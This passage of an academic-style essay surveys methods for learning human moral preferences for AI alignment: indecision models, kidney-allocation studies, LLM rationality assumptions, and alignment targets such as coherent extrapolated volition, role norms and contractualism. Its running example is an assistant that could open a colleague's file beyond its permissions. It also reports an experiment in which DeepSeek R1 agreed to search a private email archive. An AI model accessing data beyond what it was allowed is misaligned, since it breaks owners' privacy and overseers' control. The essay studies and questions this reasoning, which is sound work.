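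None of this refutes the representation claim, because one function still ranks the woman's four rules. But that function has to apply to whole policies, just as the polite guest's function had to apply to "taking the last apple". If a learner scores single outcomes, her concern for the overall pattern may look like inconsistency, and Flanigan and Si suggest that this explains some of the apparent noise in people's answers.

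They propose asking people to state their priorities in words, translating these into utility functions, and using comparisons only to estimate the weights. They haven't tested this on real people, and the translation would involve choices of its own. "Save the most people", for example, could mean doing so as often as possible or without exception. A learner would also still need questions about whole rules to find the weight of a priority that can't be detected from single cases.

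### When people cannot decide

Someone might be unable to choose between saving her mother and saving 1,000 strangers, or between letting a trolley hit a plastic bag and letting it hit an old sandwich. Flanigan and Si call the first state conflict and the second indifference. To tell them apart, their model adds up the evidence for each option separately. If there is little evidence in total, the person is indifferent. If there is a lot but it is nearly balanced between the two options, she is in conflict.

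Suppose a person cares about a choice only if the evidence for the two options totals at least 0.4, and can decide only if the gap between them is at least 40% of that total. With evidence of 0.5 for one option and 0.4 for the other, the total is 0.9 and the gap is only 0.1, so she is in conflict. With 0.15 and 0.05, the gap is again 0.1, but the total is only 0.2, so she is indifferent. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap, so it treats the two choices as identical. Conflict also resembles incommensurability, because slightly improving one option may not resolve it.

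Most studies make people choose even when they are undecided. To test how this affects accuracy, Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people who gave different weights to five features of a candidate for some benefit. The learner assumed that every answer followed the Bradley-Terry model, but the simulated people used some other method whenever they were undecided. The table gives losses as shares of the range between the best and worst available choices.

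| What the person does when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Goes by her most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small because the learned weights still pointed in roughly the right direction, although they were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When people favoured candidates like themselves, the weights shifted towards their own characteristics in 35 of the 40 runs, so the learner recorded a bias as part of their values. Such weights might be good enough for routine decisions, but would poorly describe what someone cares about.

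People could instead say that they are undecided. In another simulation, which used the thresholds of 0.4 and 40%, Flanigan and Si measured each learner's total error across all the weights, where the worst possible total was 2. When the learner used reports of indecision, its error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. With only forced choices, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people chose exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes. Reports of indecision therefore cut the number of questions needed for the same accuracy by at least three-quarters.

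"I can't decide" can narrow down the weights much further than a choice of A, because it shows that the evidence for A and B is close or weak, while a choice of A shows only that the evidence for A is stronger. Discarding the undecided answers worked worst, with an error of 0.34, because it left a skewed sample. Asking people to separate conflict from indifference hardly sped up learning, although a system could reasonably toss a coin when people are indifferent, as with the plastic bag, and shouldn't when they are conflicted, as with someone's mother.

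These are favourable conditions for the method. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, while real people might say they are undecided to avoid thinking. The learner also chose its own questions, and Flanigan and Si expect smaller gains when it can't. The learner with ideal forced choices did better when indecision was most widespread, but real people are unlikely to resolve that much indecision with exactly the right kind of noise.

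### How people say they choose a patient

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) to find out how people choose between patients. The participants discussed which facts about a patient should count, then made three choices, each between two patients, and explained their reasoning.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the figures. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because one bereaved child's suffering already seemed enormous and comparing it with that of two seemed wrong. Another looked first at the years of life a patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the years were close. A third gave each patient a point for every advantage, then gave more weight to the important advantages. A fourth cared more about time on the waiting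 list when the patients were otherwise similar.

A model that adds up weighted features can't reproduce most of these methods, because it has to count the step from one dependent to two as much as the step from none to one. It also gives each feature the same weight regardless of the patients' other features. The participant who considered dependents only when the years were close poses a deeper problem. Suppose "close" means within five years, and there are three patients.

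| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

The rule picks A over B and B over C, because the years are close and the first patient in each pair has more dependents. But A and C are eight years apart, so it picks C over A. Since the choices form a cycle, no scoring formula can fit them, however complicated. The interviewers didn't test whether this participant would really choose in a cycle. If she did, she might well call it a mistake, as most people did in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment when they saw they had violated transitivity. But she could still think that small differences in life expectancy shouldn't decide who gets a kidney.

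Some participants also cared about whether a patient had behaved irresponsibly in the past, or whether it was fair to penalise someone for something outside their control. Keswani and colleagues note that these concerns don't fit easily into a calculation of future benefits. Defenders of the separate-structure view would expect this poor fit, although a modeller can always add past conduct as another feature.

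The interviews also showed doubts and changes of mind that a list of answers would leave out. Four people changed their minds about a feature while explaining themselves, and six said they were unsure of their judgements. One chose a patient with a dependent and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." When Flanigan and Si reviewed the transcripts, they found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 interviews. That proportion is probably higher than usual, because the interviewers deliberately chose difficult comparisons.

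People's explanations may not match what went on in their heads, and each participant made only three choices, too few to check. When the interviewers described several strategies, many participants also said that weighting features and comparing the totals matched their thinking best. They could say which features mattered more but couldn't give precise weights.

### Whether a more faithful model predicts better

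Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built some of these methods into a model with two stages. In the first stage, the model edits each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some". In the second, it adds up the edited features and compares the totals, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. A patient's score is therefore

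V(x) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … ,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the patient's features and each h is an editing rule that the model learns from the person's answers. If every h is a straight line, this is the ordinary linear model. The editing rule for one feature can also depend on another, so that years of life might matter only for patients without dependents.

They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the answers for training and the rest for testing. The table gives the average share of test answers that each kind of model predicted correctly.

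| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% |
| Linear (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |

The linear model is a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are weighted sums. A different Bradley-Terry baseline also reached 90% accuracy in the first study but only 78% in the second, so accuracy presumably depends more on how a model calculates its scores than on the formula that turns them into probabilities.

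The two-stage model is only slightly more accurate than the linear model, but it shows more about how people decide. For one participant, it predicted 78% of answers and the linear model 76%. It also showed that this person cared much more about the difference between no dependents and one than between one and two, and considered years of life only when a patient had no dependents. The linear model missed both patterns. Cousins and colleagues also simulated five decision-makers whose rules they knew. The two-stage model predicted 89% of their answers and the linear model 85%, even though the simulated people used thresholds and other shortcuts that a linear model can't represent.

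These results support a good defence of simple models. A linear model has one weight per feature, so a learner can estimate the weights from the few dozen answers a person is willing to give. A more flexible model needs more data, and with too little it can overfit, meaning it learns chance patterns in the training answers that don't recur. That would explain why the neural network and the random forest did worse than the linear model, although Cousins and colleagues didn't test this. There may also be little left to predict, because people answer repeated kidney questions too inconsistently for us to expect any model to get much beyond 90% accuracy. Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough in some applications, such as online recommendations.

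For moral decisions, the defence works only as long as new cases resemble the old ones and nobody needs to know the reasons. In these studies, the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, so a model with the wrong rule could still do well on both. An accurate model can also give bad advice. A model that perfectly fits the answers of the woman who wanted to share kidneys between north and south produces a policy she would reject.

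Like the account it was meant to improve on, the two-stage model gives every patient a score. It therefore can't represent a person who ignores small differences, or the cycle between A, B and C, which it has to treat as an error. Cousins and colleagues say that their axioms describe the ideal process a person would prefer to follow, and that real decisions sometimes violate them. They ask whether a system built this way is aligned with the process people use or with an idealised version of it.

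### How rational language models expect people to be

A language model could help learn people's moral preferences by predicting what they would choose or explaining what their choices reveal. Both depend on what the model has learned about how people decide. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict 9,831 choices that people had already made between gambles. They compared the models' predictions with those of a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

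When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated with the rule at 0.94, while people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. The predictions correlated with the real choices at 0.61. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models 47 examples of someone choosing a set of objects, and asked what the person liked. GPT-4o's answers correlated with people's at 0.97. But people apparently also overestimate how rational others are, so agreement with human observers is weak evidence that a system has understood someone's values. The donut-shop test by Evans and colleagues relied on such observers, so it is weaker evidence too.

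It is unclear whether the finding holds for the models of 2026, because recent studies mostly examine what models choose for themselves, not what they predict people will choose. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three pairs of gambles, presented in various ways, to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the payoff-maximising rule at between 0.86 and 1. People's choices correlated with it at 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the rule. No leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise reports that deliberate reasoning pushes models towards maximising value. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) finds that differences between models and people in strategic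 games have persisted across generations of models.

A model that chooses rationally could still correctly predict that people won't. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) finds that models' choices are consistent with maximising utility, but notes progress in predicting human behaviour, sometimes with special prompting or training. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. As recently as October, *Cross-Centaur* (2026) described how accurately language models can stand in for people as an open empirical question.

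The evidence therefore suggests that the tendency persists in models' own choices, at least when they reason about gambles, but it doesn't show that current models still overestimate how rational people are. It is also weak evidence about moral judgement, where there is no average payoff to compute. A more relevant test would give current models half of a person's kidney choices and have them predict the rest. Researchers could then check whether the models' mistakes cluster where the person ignored a small difference, applied a threshold or couldn't decide.

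## What an AI system should infer, on each view

A system that can predict someone's moral judgements still has to determine which of them to act on. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates choosing what an AI system should be aligned with from finding out what people want and keeping up when the target changes. The views compared here disagree about what the target should be.

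*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that shows how the views differ. An AI research assistant works for Mark, a scientist whose deadline for a $1 million grant is close. The proposal needs one figure from a file belonging to a collaborator, who is away and can't be reached. The assistant knows that it shouldn't open files outside its permissions, but a mistake in the folder's settings lets it read this one. Suppose Mark asks it to open the file.

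| Target | What the assistant has to find out | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function, corrected for mistakes | Whether Mark would still want the file opened if he were making no mistake | His choices and beliefs, and a model of his errors |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better | Everyone's present values, and a model of how they would change |
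| Norms, reasons or roles | What a good assistant may do with a colleague's files, and why | Rules, judgements about good assistance and people's reasons |
| Agreement | Whether the owner and everyone else affected would consent | What each of them would gain or lose, with and without an agreement |

### A utility function without the mistakes

Mark has never opened a colleague's private files. On the rational-plus-error view, the assistant should infer his values from this record, but he has never before faced a case where a million dollars depended on such a file.

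De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. People care about far more than they ever get a chance to show. He has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone can guess that he wouldn't want one there, because he presumably values his health. He argues that machines could also infer unseen values from known ones, since people value many things as a means to others. On his account, the value of an outcome o is

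V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of another outcome xᵢ.

His example is a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to her and the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 1.5 to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. An ordinary utility function records that she wants the vaccine but not why, so a learner that relies on one might conclude that she values being vaccinated for its own sake. It also couldn't infer that she wants to avoid flu.

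The same method gives the assistant two explanations of Mark's record. Suppose the figure is worth 50 to him, a leak is worth -100, and opening the file adds one percentage point to the chance of a leak. If he leaves private files closed only to prevent leaks, leaving this one closed is worth 1, so the assistant should open it. If he also thinks it is wrong to read a colleague's files without permission, and gives this a weight of 60, the assistant should leave it closed. On an ordinary day, with nothing to gain, Mark would leave the file closed in either case, so his record doesn't show which explanation is right. The structure of his values therefore helps the assistant only once it knows which of them are basic.

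De Font-Reaulx proposes to resolve such ambiguity by combining behaviour with what the system already knows about the person. If a man who hates anchovies picks up a can of them, he has probably mistaken it for tuna. But to learn why Mark leaves files alone, the assistant would have to ask him for his reasons, and defenders of the separate-structure view think it should have been collecting reasons from the start. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do when someone's values rest on false beliefs, as when a smoker thinks smoking is harmless.

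Even a perfect model of Mark's values would count the owner's interests only as far as Mark cares about them. One remedy is to combine everyone's utility functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. It applies when the AI and all the people affected maximise expected utility and hold the same beliefs, and the AI prefers one option to another whenever all of them do. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, so it can't determine how much of the owner's privacy Mark's grant is worth.

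The answers in such a sum may also address the wrong question. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would personally enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted stories. This is good evidence of what they would enjoy, but it does little to establish whether anyone ought to provide such a model.

People's values can change too. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, simple models predicted people's answers less accurately over time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while using a system, so high satisfaction doesn't show whether the system gave them what they wanted or changed what they wanted. A defender of the corrected utility function could treat manipulation as another source of error, but she would then need a way to distinguish it from persuasion, which the utility function doesn't provide.

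### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious version of this target corrects all of humanity at once. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004 as "coherent extrapolated volition". *Positive Alignment* (2026) explains that people's current wishes are probably confused, biased, ignorant and inconsistent, so it would be a mistake for a superintelligence simply to grant them.

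Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later version of the idea, in which the AI works out what existing people would want if they knew everything it knows, could think as fast as it does, had considered all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. It then does what they would want, to the extent that most of them would want the same things.

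Unlike the ideal observers of Firth and Harsanyi, coherent extrapolated volition starts from real people and keeps whatever partiality or principles survive the process. The original wording, quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, also imagines that we "were more the people we wished we were". That partly answers Rosati's worry that a fully informed person would be a stranger to her present self, since her own ideals guide the change. It doesn't help someone whose ideals come from bad influences, unless the extra knowledge would lead her to give up those ideals.

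Nobody has ever observed a person with these abilities, so developers couldn't check a model of what such people would want against real cases. Extrapolated people might also disagree with one another, or, like the SuperReasoner of Infante and colleagues, find that their reasons don't settle a question. Yudkowsky's answer is the convergence condition, which stops the AI from imposing one group's extrapolated wishes on everyone else. But the more people disagree, the less guidance the AI gets. *Positive Alignment* doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and aims instead at many goals pursued by many people.

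Coherent extrapolated volition might give no answer to Mark's request. Better-informed people would presumably all value both research and privacy, but they could still disagree about whether a grant justifies opening a colleague's file. They could also converge on a strict rule against it, in which case the method would support the refusal. Arbital presents the method as intended for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets, so it was not meant for a research assistant.

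### Norms, reasons and roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, a cluster of four claims:

1. People's behaviour is roughly what maximising a utility function would produce.
2. Rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

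They argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about those things but a poor target in themselves. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, because people are willing to trade quality against cost when they shop. But a reward function learned from one kind of task is unlikely to apply to another.

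Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant admits that it may not know what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, respects the values behind a request as well as the request itself, and takes other people's values into account. A good human assistant in Mark's office would probably tell him about the faulty setting, keep trying to reach the owner and draft the proposal with a gap where the figure should go. The size of the grant would matter less than on the rational-plus-error view, because the question is what the role permits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't fully define the role and think society will have to do so collectively.

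They also think developers already train models for roles, even if engineers call it learning human preferences. When annotators compare two replies, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would like for themselves. Training on these comparisons therefore teaches a model the standards of a role.

This affects how we should read a survey by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They examined 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 87% used utility maximisation. 82% used preferences to represent values, while only 9% based values on principles, and 79% neither defined nor described values.

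The survey drew its papers from those citing four influential works, mostly on learning from human feedback. That method maximises a learned reward, so a high count for utility maximisation was almost guaranteed, and Smart and colleagues say it isn't surprising. They also argue that using the method commits a person to believing that values are individual, static and rational. That doesn't follow if the reward can represent how well a reply meets the standards of a role. The more troubling finding is that so few papers say what they mean by values, because readers can't tell whether the reward was supposed to represent values of that kind or the standards of a role.

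Some of the survey's other counts are less reliable. Annotators agreed 84% of the time about whether a paper used utility maximisation, but only 53% of the time about whether its account of values was "thin" or "thick". The finding that just 3% of papers gave thick accounts is therefore weak evidence. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at about 85%, but the rates they list for 15 questions average 70%.

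A thick account of a value includes the reasons and social setting that give it meaning. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems and institutions should use thick models of value because the usual alternatives, preference rankings and written principles, leave too much out. A preference ranking looks the same whether someone puts work before family out of ambition or because of social pressure. A written principle such as "be helpful" can be read in several ways. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, it could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. A thick model restricts what can count as a value and records how values justify one another, but leaves people to decide which values to hold.

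Their main example is a method called moral graph elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some people at first wanted to tell her not to have the abortion because of the Bible, but came to focus on whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one such value to another would become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph that shows which values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

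That is impressive agreement on a divisive subject, but the format favours considerations that people can weigh. Someone who thinks abortion is forbidden holds a constraint, and an interview that turns it into a concern about mentors may have changed her view instead of recording it. Similarly, "never open a colleague's files without permission" might become "pay attention to your colleague's trust", which a large enough grant could outweigh. Edelman and colleagues partly answer this, because their "thick" models also include those that tie norms to a community's actual practices. They concede that the whole approach is "still mostly theoretical" and has few implementations.

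An AI system whose target is based on people's reasons needs data about those reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) notes that most tests of moral reasoning in language models check only whether a model's verdicts match people's, and it also compares the reasons each gives. In the case of Mark's assistant, one person might refuse to open the file because its contents could be sensitive, and another because the owner hasn't agreed. If the assistant learned that the file was harmless, the first objection would no longer apply, but the second would. But, as with the kidney interviews, people's stated reasons may not be what led them to their verdicts.

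Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, so a system can't just copy whatever a community does. Even a sensible norm can fail in an unusual case. If an assistant keeps the file closed because it lacks the owner's permission, Mark loses a million dollars even when the owner would happily have said yes.

### What the owner would agree to

On the contractualist view, the assistant's target is what the people affected would agree to. Levine, Chater and colleagues argued that people reach such agreements through cheap shortcuts, and Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems do the same. In their formal version, the assistant chooses whichever method m gives the highest expected value of

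Π Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ),

where xₘ is the arrangement that the method leads to, the first term multiplies together everyone's gains from it, and C is the cost of using the method.

Suppose there may be a deal over the file that would leave Mark better off by 10 and the owner by 2, so the product of their gains is 20. Applying the rule takes 1 unit of effort and leaves both where they were. Simulating a negotiation takes 3 units and would find the deal if it exists. If the chance that it exists is p, simulation is worth 20p − 3 and applying the rule is worth −1, so the assistant should simulate whenever p is above 10%.

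The threshold this formula gives depends on the units in which we measure utility. If we measured the owner's utility in units a hundred times smaller, his gain would be 200, the product would be 2,000 and the threshold would fall to 0.1%, though nothing about either person had changed. On its own, Nash's solution doesn't depend on these units, but somebody would have to fix them before subtracting a cost. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make their proposal precise.

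They tested the general idea on four models from 2025: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They developed their prompts on 130 variations of the story about Hank and his neighbour's property, then tested the models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a rule would do little harm and benefit everyone. In the 120 easy cases, it would do more harm and benefit one person slightly. In the easy version of Mark's case, for example, he wants a date for a footnote, and the folder holds confidential genetic data about patients.

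| Instructions to the model | Length of output | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | Very short | Nearly perfect | Noticeably lower |
| Apply the most obvious rules | Short | Nearly perfect | Low |
| Simulate a negotiation | Longest | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Choose between rules and negotiation | In between | Nearly perfect | High |

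When the models could choose their method, they mostly used rules for easy cases and negotiation for hard ones. The benefit was clearest for o4-mini, the smallest model, so stronger models may need this guidance less. In one hard case, an assistant could rescue a project by searching an unreachable colleague's private email archive. DeepSeek R1 refused when it answered directly or applied rules, but agreed to the search when it simulated a negotiation, reasoning that the colleague would share in the bonus and keep her job.

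"Accuracy" here means agreement with the researchers, who decided, based on what would benefit everyone, that the right answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. In the negotiation prompt, they told the models to find the solution that would benefit everyone, treat it as the moral answer and ignore any prior ideas about rights. The experiment shows that models can carry out contractualist reasoning and save effort by doing it selectively, but not that the reasoning gives the right answers. A defender of strict privacy would mark the hard cases about private files and emails differently.

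Even by contractualist standards, the answer to Mark's case is doubtful. The grant would fund Mark's research group, but the story doesn't mention whether the owner belongs to it. If he would gain nothing, the product is zero and he has no reason to agree. The models were also told to assume that their answer wouldn't set a precedent. But a widely used assistant would do the same thing in every similar case, so closing a folder would no longer keep out an AI that thought the owner wouldn't mind. Levine and colleagues' shortcuts include asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing. That test might well rule out opening the file, but the models weren't offered it in this experiment.

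A contractualist assistant needs to know a lot about people who aren't present. Levine and colleagues suggest collecting rules from democratic institutions and local communities, and examples of reasoning from mediators and philosophers. These sources don't show what this particular owner would want, so the assistant has to guess whether the owner would agree, and its user benefits if it guesses that the owner would.

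*Position* (2026) makes a different criticism, that people with harmful values may negotiate an agreement that endorses them. It would set non-negotiable minimum standards first, even though these rule out many of the preferences people really have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who also favour contractualism when an AI system affects many people, could reply that they want standards the system's makers can justify to each person, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. That would exclude many harmful agreements, but the result would depend on what counts as reasonable, just as the minimum standards depend on who sets them.

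People may also fail to agree at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that each group can then run its own system, if that system has little effect on outsiders. Where the effects on others are serious, they expect people to agree more easily on a few norms than on a way of ranking every outcome. Running separate systems doesn't help Mark, because the file belongs to someone else.

### Judging the machine and its designers

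Developers who ask people for moral judgements also have to decide whose conduct to ask about. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) told 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Diverting the train would save them but kill a miner on a side track. Each participant judged one of four agents.

| Agent that participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The agent should do it |
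|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

There was no significant difference between the repairman and the robot. But mentioning that engineers had programmed the robot lowered approval on both questions, by 9 and 10 percentage points. Participants were also clearly less likely to think that engineers should program the robot to divert the train than that the robot should divert it. Approval of the engineers was about 8 points lower than approval of the repairman on each question, but this difference is on the border of statistical significance. Although the engineers' involvement made some participants stricter, most people in every group still favoured diverting the train.

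Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or to giving a machine such a decision at all. In participants' written comments, the complaint that robots aren't moral agents was most common for the programmed robot, appearing in 12.4% of comments, compared with 5.6% for the engineers. That makes the second explanation less convincing for the engineers, although a language model sorted the comments and Chen and Xie treat this analysis as tentative.

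The answers also make it hard to infer a single ranking. Of the 333 participants who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 said the agent should do it anyway. If the right act is always the highest-ranked one, an act can't be both impermissible and what the agent should do. A learner given only answers about what the agent should do would miss that these 89 people thought diverting the train broke a moral prohibition.

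People might forgive Mark for looking at the file himself and still object to a company that trains every assistant to open files whenever it predicts that the owner would agree. If they object to the policy, a learner shouldn't treat the two judgements as inconsistent and average them, because the company is deciding about everyone's files and Mark is deciding about one. Asking only about Mark would not reveal the objection, much as asking about one kidney at a time did not reveal the woman's wish to divide the kidneys fairly between north and south.
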